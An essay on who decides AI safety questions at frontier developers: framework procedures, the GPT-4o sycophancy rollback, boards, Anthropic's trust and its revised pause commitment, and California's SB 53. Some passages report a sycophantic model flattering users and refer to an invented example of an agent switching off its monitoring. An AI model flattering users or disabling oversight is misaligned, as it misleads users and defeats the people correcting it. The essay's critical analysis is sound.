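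Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear what the company now has to do. The policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not named such a model. It had also revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows, because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. That aim is reasonable, but the company writes the definition, holds most of the data and decides when the threshold is met, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether a revision improves the definition or just makes it more convenient for the company.

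Anthropic may rewrite its policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering changes that would preserve human control over the development of new models, although version 3.4 was still in force in mid-November.

### Google DeepMind: approval by council

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and its staff run tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. Under the September 2025 version, the company prepares a safety case before releasing a model that has reached such a level, and before some large internal deployments. The February 2025 version named three councils that might approve the company's response: one for the safety of very advanced AI, one for responsibility and safety in general, and one for compliance across Google. It joined them with "and/or",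 so a reader could not tell which would decide in a given case.

The table compares the three procedures, using the 2025 texts for Google DeepMind.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who measures** | Internal testers | Internal specialists | Internal testers |
| **Who recommends** | Safety Advisory Group | The specialists, with colleagues' comments | Staff who prepare the response plan or safety case |
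| **Who decides** | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| **Who may reverse it** | The board | The policy gives no procedure, but the board has authority over the chief executive | Not clearly stated |
| **What the company records** | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report, internal comments and the decision | Response plan and safety case |

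### When the decision-maker also owns the launch date

A chief executive who decides whether a model is safe enough has usually also promised it to customers and investors. If he delays it, he faces the consequences at once and everybody knows who is responsible. If he releases it and something goes wrong, the harm may come later, fall on strangers and be hard to trace. Even an honest person in this position will tend to find the arguments for release a little more convincing. Linda Ham was in a similar position during Columbia's last flight.

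Staff know what answer would be welcome, so they may soften a recommendation before it reaches the chief executive, or hold it back until they have better evidence. He then sees a recommendation to launch with conditions and can truthfully say that he followed his experts' advice.

There are good reasons, though, to make one person responsible for both the product and its safety. Somebody has to weigh the product's benefits against its risks, and an officer who answers only for safety has little reason to approve anything. A single decision-maker is also easier to hold to account because they can't shift the blame to a committee. And a separate safety officer with a formal veto may not use it against the person who sets their pay.

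Anthropic's requirement for a second signature partly addresses this problem. Its effectiveness depends on whether the officer can refuse without risking their job, and on whether a disagreement delays the release. If it does, the people who want to release the model have to persuade the officer, but if the chief executive can settle the disagreement, the officer has to persuade him, which is roughly the position Thiokol's engineers were in.

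### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The frameworks cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Many other safety decisions don't go through that chain, including one of the best-documented safety decisions at OpenAI.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them, and could encourage their anger or support impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

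Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and did not identify sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

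The testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, except that the numbers in this case were misleading. People often enjoy flattery, so a measure of whether users liked the model would count sycophancy as an improvement. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Companies also need user approval to grow, so commercial pressure could affect the decision through an ordinary test result, without any manager overruling the experts for money.

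Releasing the update was easier to defend than launching a shuttle, because OpenAI could withdraw it within days. The company could therefore reasonably accept more uncertainty, but only if somebody watched for the fault after the release.

OpenAI promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release, even if it couldn't measure them perfectly. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even small updates, having failed to announce this one because it expected the effects to be subtle. These changes give testers' unease a formal role in the decision, but somebody at OpenAI still has to judge how much unease is enough to block a release.

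### The account that OpenAI did not report to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the attacker's ChatGPT account since June 2025. The company's automated systems had flagged conversations about gun violence. According to the newspaper, about a dozen employees discussed what to do and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

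OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account in June 2025 and considered reporting it, but concluded that the activity did not pose a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, its standard for a referral. The company argued that reporting people too readily could also do harm, particularly to young people and their families. It contacted the police after the attack. The details of the argument among employees come from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

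This decision is easier to condemn in hindsight. A service with hundreds of millions of users will host many violent conversations, most of them from people who will never hurt anybody, and reporting them all to the police would be a serious intrusion. Nobody can be sure that a report in June would have prevented an attack eight months later.

The standard itself is easier to criticise. It required evidence that the danger was imminent, which a company that sees only a person's chats will rarely have. The police might have been able to combine the chats with other information, such as earlier visits to the home, but only if OpenAI told them about the chats. The employees who wanted to report the account therefore had to meet a standard of proof that was hard to reach without help from the police.

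Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the decision for eight months, so outsiders could not question it. After the attack, Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for referrals, set up a direct contact with the national police and acknowledged that it would have reported the account under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

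### The three lines model and internal audit

Other industries have a standard way of separating the people who take risks from those who check them, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the three lines model. The first line is the operating teams, who build and run things and manage the risks that arise from their work. The second line is risk oversight, where specialists set standards and monitor and challenge the operating teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing what they claim and reports to the board.

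At an AI developer, the researchers and product teams would be the first line, and a safety or compliance team would be the second. The boundary between them is often unclear, because the same safety researchers may design a safeguard, test it and recommend a launch. Few developers describe anything like the third line in their frameworks.

Internal auditors work for the company, or for a firm it hires, but the board approves their plan and receives their findings. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that auditors should in principle be able to see any internal information. An outside tester usually examines one model within an agreed scope, whereas an internal auditor could also check whether the company follows its own framework, how staff use models before release, and whether warnings reach the people who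 decide. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone currently provides independent assurance on these matters.

They distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance, and the costs differ a great deal:

| What the auditors examine | Example | Cost | Effect on releases | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether a test really measures a dangerous capability | High, because it needs scarce specialists | Can hold up a launch | Quickly |
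| Surrounding systems | Whether monitoring would catch an employee or an AI agent misusing access | Medium | Usually small | More slowly |
| Governance | Whether anyone can override a safety objection without a record | Low | Adds paperwork | Slowest |

Governance audits therefore seem like the obvious place to start. They are cheap, ordinary auditors already know how to do them, and they examine the part of the chain that failed at NASA. An auditor reviewing the GPT-4o decision could have asked what happened to the testers' comments and who had the authority to delay the release. After a few such reviews, a board would know whether decision-makers regularly overrode this kind of warning when the metrics were good.

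However, an audit would rarely help in the week of a launch. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would come well after roughly two out of three launches. More frequent audits take up the time of the people working to make the models safe. Giving auditors access to code and test results also creates another way for secrets to leak, although a company can limit this risk by giving them access only briefly or in a secure room.

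Making auditors independent is harder than giving them access. Auditors on the company's payroll know its systems well but may hesitate to criticise a powerful founder. An outside firm may be more willing to do so, but it also wants its contract renewed. An AI developer could avoid the funding problem that weakened NASA's safety staff by letting the board set the audit budget and decide who runs the audit team.

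### How the published frameworks score

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The 65 weighted criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper includes the passages and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

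Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which means companies could make up much of the shortfall without inventing new methods. This was especially true of governance, where the median was 20 per cent and combining the best existing practices would have scored 75 per cent.

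Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having an executive risk officer, a senior person with overall charge of risk, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role. The other eight developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Independent challenge was also weak, with seven of the 12 scoring zero on involving internal audit. Stelling and colleagues add that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say or a veto.

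These scores measure what a company has written down, so a developer with good habits but a vague document will score badly, and one that ignores an excellent document will score well. A company that scores zero for an executive risk officer may still manage risk in another way, as OpenAI does with its advisory group. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment. Readers who doubt that AI companies should be run like nuclear power stations will find the low totals less alarming. These objections don't affect the finding about vetoes, which anyone can check by reading the documents.

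The assessment also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Anthropic does keep a public list of changes to its policy, which makes it easier to follow what happened to its best-known promise.

### What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other companies did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this commitment as part of a system of safety levels, each with its own required protections.

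Anthropic loosened some details of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* early on. In October 2024, it reported finishing one round of tests three days late and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests (Anthropic, 2026). By May 2025, the policy allowed for the possibility that a model would need stronger protections before they were ready, provided that the company acted promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The company still had to meet an absolute standard, regardless of what its competitors did.

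In its rewrite of 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to that standard. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its own safety goals are public targets that it will grade itself against, and it calls them "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has good protections, until its own are at least as good.

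Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop in that situation if its protections were inadequate. The new one instead requires a report that compares Anthropic's models with its competitors', sets out the benefits of continuing and describes what the company did to persuade governments to act. The board and the trust must approve the report if the comparison plays a major part in the decision.

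Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its rules was that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also had growing trouble applying the old rules. Two weeks before the rewrite, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its research thresholds was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

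Critics think the change gives up the most valuable part of the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. The blogger accepted that these decisions had been expensive but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

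Amodei's list is evidence of what the company intends, but it isn't a commitment that others can hold the company to. A promise to pause matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, as it would in a close race. Every other developer can also use Anthropic's reasoning, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. OpenAI's framework already lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors in this way could weaken standards across the industry.

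If a pause by Anthropic would lead other developers to slow down as well, the company lost a useful form of influence by giving up its old promise to pause. Otherwise, the promise might have taken a relatively careful company out of the race, or Anthropic might have rewritten it when the time came. Experience so far can't settle the question, because Anthropic never had to choose between keeping the promise and losing its position.

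Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. In November it put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company was willing to slow down without a rule requiring it, but it chose the length of the delay and could shorten it without breaking its policy.

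## Boards, trusts and shareholders

A board of directors can order a delay like Anthropic's, or cancel one. It can set duties in advance, for instance by requiring its approval for the riskiest releases. It can demand information, block a release or attach conditions to it. It can also replace the chief executive if it has lost confidence in him.

These powers are most useful before a launch, when directors who hear about a worrying test result can ask for more tests. After a launch, they may be able to do little except withdraw the model or punish someone. The most drastic of these powers is dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

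### What directors owe, and who can enforce it

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts rarely punish directors for a decision that turns out badly. But directors do have a duty of oversight, which the courts developed from a 1996 case called Caremark. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's main risks to their attention, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. A shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness, so most of these claims fail.

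In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for receiving reports on food safety, which the court considered critical because the company sold only food. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI developer would be unwise to leave oversight of dangerous capabilities entirely to management.

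Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to pursue its shareholders' interests, while those of a public benefit corporation must balance these against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The status gives directors legal cover to turn down a profitable release, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for this reason.

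Making directors use that freedom is much harder. Under the Delaware statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily meet this threshold, but a person harmed by a model could not sue on this ground without owning enough stock. Even a qualifying shareholder would probably lose if the directors had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could defend.

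Anthropic made a similar criticism when it explained why it wanted an additional safeguard. It argued that the legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Whether directors protect the public's interest therefore depends largely on who chooses them and what information they receive.

### Texas City and Boeing: boards without the right information

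On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people. BP then appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. In its January 2007 report, the panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, from process safety, which concerns preventing leaks, fires and explosions.

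BP took its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, but a site can have fewer falls every year while its pressure equipment deteriorates. The Baker panel found that BP's process safety systems worked much less well than the company thought. The board had relied on what corporate management presented to it, and the panel concluded that the directors had not made sure management ran an effective system.

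People at the refinery knew more about the danger than BP's board did. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, described a survey taken shortly before it in which workers expressed an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The Baker panel recommended that BP's board appoint an independent monitor to report to the directors on process safety for at least five years. The monitor would give the board information that did not depend on the managers it was judging.

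An AI developer's board could make the same mistake with a chart of harmful chatbot answers. If the number falls each quarter, the directors may reasonably conclude that ordinary users are better protected. But the chart does not measure whether an agent would switch off its monitoring software, as in the invented example.

Boeing's board allegedly had even less information. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to proceed. The shareholders had cited Boeing's board records to argue that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly and that managers were not required to report to the board about it. According to the complaint, the board treated the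 first crash mainly as a publicity problem, and directors could choose whether to join its first call about the accident.

The judge was deciding whether these allegations, if true, would amount to a breach of duty. The case settled later that year, without a trial, for $237.5 million. The money came from the directors' insurers rather than the directors themselves. It went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, and the families of the dead received nothing from this lawsuit. The case still gave other boards a good reason to create a safety committee and keep minutes of its discussions.

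OpenAI and Anthropic both have such committees, so it would be difficult to accuse their directors of having no system at all. Their boards could more easily repeat BP's failure, in which the board received regular reports about the wrong thing.

### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the business. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the board's directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company without getting a board seat. On paper, these arrangements gave the directors unusual freedom to put safety before money.

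On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and said this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

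In 2025, Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, described two incidents of this kind. Altman had told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the records and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and a director heard about it from an employee rather than from Altman.

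Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, gave a sworn deposition in October 2025 for Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accuses the company of betraying its charitable purpose. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said he had not shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

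Sutskever's testimony also helps Altman's side. Much of the memo's evidence came from one executive, Mira Murati, and he acknowledged that he had not checked some of the claims with other people involved. He described the board's process as rushed and the directors as inexperienced. He had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, was soon working to bring Altman back. Over the weekend investors pressed the directors to reverse his dismissal, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. TIME pointed out that many of the staff owned valuable equity, and a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk. Some probably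 also thought the dismissal was unjust, since nobody had explained it to them.

Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted for the dismissal, stayed on, and two new directors joined him.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, and that it had the authority to do so, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had acted without conducting a full inquiry, notifying important stakeholders in advance or giving Altman a chance to respond. According to the summary, concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the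 dismissal.

This last finding can be reconciled with Toner's account, although the two seem to contradict each other. The directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including what he told them about safety reviews. They did not dismiss him to stop a particular model. A board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it cannot properly use its other powers, because it doesn't know which releases to question.

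OpenAI's directors had a stronger case for removing the chief executive than their short statement suggested, but they handled the removal badly. They had spent weeks establishing that he owed them an explanation, then gave almost none to the people who could reverse their decision. Employees and Microsoft had an effective veto because OpenAI could not train models without staff and computing power, although the law did not require the directors to satisfy either group. A fuller explanation might have kept enough employees on the board's side, but it might also have failed, because a share sale was approaching and Microsoft had offered everyone a job.

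### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could influence this arrangement because they supervise charities and had to consider whether OpenAI was giving away charitable assets. They agreed not to oppose it, on several conditions. One is that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety or security. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance shareholders'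 interests with other interests, and it applies to the decisions on which investors are most likely to want something other than what the mission requires.

Another condition concerned the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had created in May 2024 with Altman as a member and made independent of management that September. Under the 2025 agreement, the committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its members do not have to prove that the company has broken a rule, so they could act on an unexplained result like the seven test runs in the invented example.

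The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but may not sit on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive. When the new structure began, nearly all the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

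These conditions fix some of the weaknesses the board had in 2023. The committee can stop a model without dismissing anybody, and its chair has a right to information that does not depend on Altman's candour. Public officials can also hold OpenAI to its promises, whereas in 2023 the board had no outside ally with legal authority.

The overlap between the two boards remains a weakness, because most of the foundation's directors would be checking decisions they had helped make at the company. The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success, through a stake worth around $130 billion at the time. It plans to spend this money on causes such as curing diseases, so a director could sincerely believe that a delay would lead to deaths by reducing what the foundation can give away. The rule about considering only the mission may not exclude this argument, because the mission is to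 benefit humanity.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the committee uses its power. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, and he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Executives may fix problems beforehand because they expect the committee to refuse, but outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening or the committee simply never objects. OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee has delayed or changed without revealing technical secrets.

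### Anthropic's trust and its founders

TIME reports that Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend in November 2023 asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not. Anthropic's safeguard was a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors but does not run the company.

Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must submit before such a sale. Trading began on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the sale had closed. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion.

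They received very little control in return. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described five classes of share, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
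| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust uses its share to elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders use theirs to elect the other three. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders' share also decides the outcome of shareholder proposals generally. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal for an independent safety audit even if every public investor voted for it.

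The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the founders' share, and a majority decides, so Dario Amodei cannot use it alone. If they cannot form a majority, the share follows the Class A holders' vote. Public investors therefore have the most power when the founders are split. For example, if the founders disagreed about whether a shareholder proposal would slow the company too much, people who had bought the stock for its growth could decide the outcome.

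The arrangement ends once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the final prospectus adds 450 days before Anthropic takes the share back, which Lichtenberg's earlier account did not mention. The trust's share has no expiry date. KSL reports that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so investors will need longer to change the board.

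#### What the trustees can do

The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei or stop a model themselves, but they can elect directors who are willing to do so and remove directors who are not. They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic says they also advise the board and the company's leaders.

Electing directors is a slow way for Anthropic's trustees to influence a launch a week away. It could work well against a persistent problem, such as a chief executive who keeps overruling the Responsible Scaling Officer, because the trustees could change the board before the next dispute. The trustees must also approve some decisions under Anthropic's scaling policy. However, the company has rewritten that policy several times, whereas the right to elect directors comes with the trust's share.

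The trust's power to elect a majority of the board is useful only if it fills its seats. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but perhaps not in a vote on delaying a model.

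The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they also depend on it for information. The four in office when Anthropic filed were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. They have the experience to recognise an evasive answer, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

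At the time of the filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience of drug approval is relevant because drug companies have to show regulators that a product is safe enough before they sell it. Neither man could easily check a test of a model's hacking ability without expert help, so an independent adviser of the kind the Baker panel recommended for BP would be useful.

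The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic used the exemption to give a seat on its nominating committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister. The committee cannot take away the trust's right to elect directors, but Anthropic's claims of independent oversight would have been more convincing if it had given the seat to an outsider.

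#### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It described this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, but did not publish the percentages required. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation before the share sale and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

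Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is a stronger check on outside investors than on the people who run the company. That would be sensible if the main danger were a shareholder demanding a quick release, but it would help much less if the founders became too confident in a model and most of their staff agreed with them.

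The override also resembles what happened at OpenAI, where employees had no formal power over the board but reversed its decision by threatening to leave together. Anthropic seems to have given its employees a formal role in any similar dispute, which might at least make the outcome more orderly. Staff may know more than the trustees about whether a safety concern is serious, and some joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they also own shares, and The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading. A trustee who wanted a long pause would be asking them to accept a lower price for those shares.

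There is a good argument for some kind of override, because five trustees who elect their own successors and answer to no shareholders would otherwise have great power over one of the world's most valuable companies, and they could make mistakes too. The public can judge the balance of power only if it knows exactly who can remove the trustees' powers, by what majority and for what reasons. OpenAI's directors appeared to have nearly complete formal authority, but it proved more limited when they used it.

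### Founders and parent companies elsewhere

At Meta, Google and xAI, no separate trust or foundation chooses the board. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and his special shares give him a majority of shareholder votes. Meta's directors can advise him against a release, but he can replace them at the next board election. Google DeepMind's executives answer to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has a large advertising business to protect and can overrule them without consulting outside shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

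SpaceX, which owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), concentrated power in Musk through its share sale, whereas Anthropic's share sale spreads power among seven people (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). xAI began as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had quietly given up that status in 2024. A legal commitment to the public offers little protection if the controlling owner can drop it without telling anyone.

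Founder control can protect safety, because a founder with a secure majority can accept a bad quarter to fix a model, while an ordinary chief executive might worry about losing his job. But safety then depends on what the founder wants, and shareholders who raise a problem can do little if he disagrees. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise policy issues at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Those shareholders had been asking for more caution, and listening to them might have cost the company less.

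### Pressure from investors who cannot outvote anyone

Anthropic's public shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike a delay. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in stock, so executives have reason to care about the price even if nobody can vote them out. The price matters more when a company has large bills. By the time its shares began trading, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. About $70 billion of that was due within a year.

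Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it could afford a six-week delay. A pause of a year or two would be harder to afford, because it would still owe its suppliers and lenders contractual payments while competitors took its customers. Those suppliers and lenders can therefore make a pause costly even without a seat on the board.

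Anthropic's statements to investors about its plans may also create pressure. Mowshowitz identified the filing's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Anthropic's scaling policy also treats a large acceleration from AI improving AI as a threshold, so the same research result could both raise the share price and be a reason to slow down.

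On the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make it easier for him to keep this promise when investors want him to hurry, but they also prevent investors from holding him to it, which leaves enforcement mainly to the directors the trust elects.

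## Regulators and governments

A government can fine a developer that breaks its own published rules, whereas Anthropic's shareholders cannot make Dario Amodei keep his promise to put safety before speed. California has had this power since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has stronger ones. The three American laws influence safety decisions indirectly, by penalizing companies that break their promises and setting deadlines for reporting accidents. None of them lets a regulator block the release of an unsafe model.

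Governments also buy AI, and they want their own country's developers to stay ahead of foreign competitors, so a developer may face one official who wants more caution and another who wants less.

### How a law enters the decision

*California SB 53* (2025), a state law archived by AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must also explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, reviews its safeguards before a release and manages the risks of using models internally.

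Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, it risked little more than embarrassment. In the invented example, this gives the safety team a new argument. The chief executive can no longer treat the framework's words about undermining human oversight as guidance, and has to ask a lawyer whether the seven strange runs fit them.

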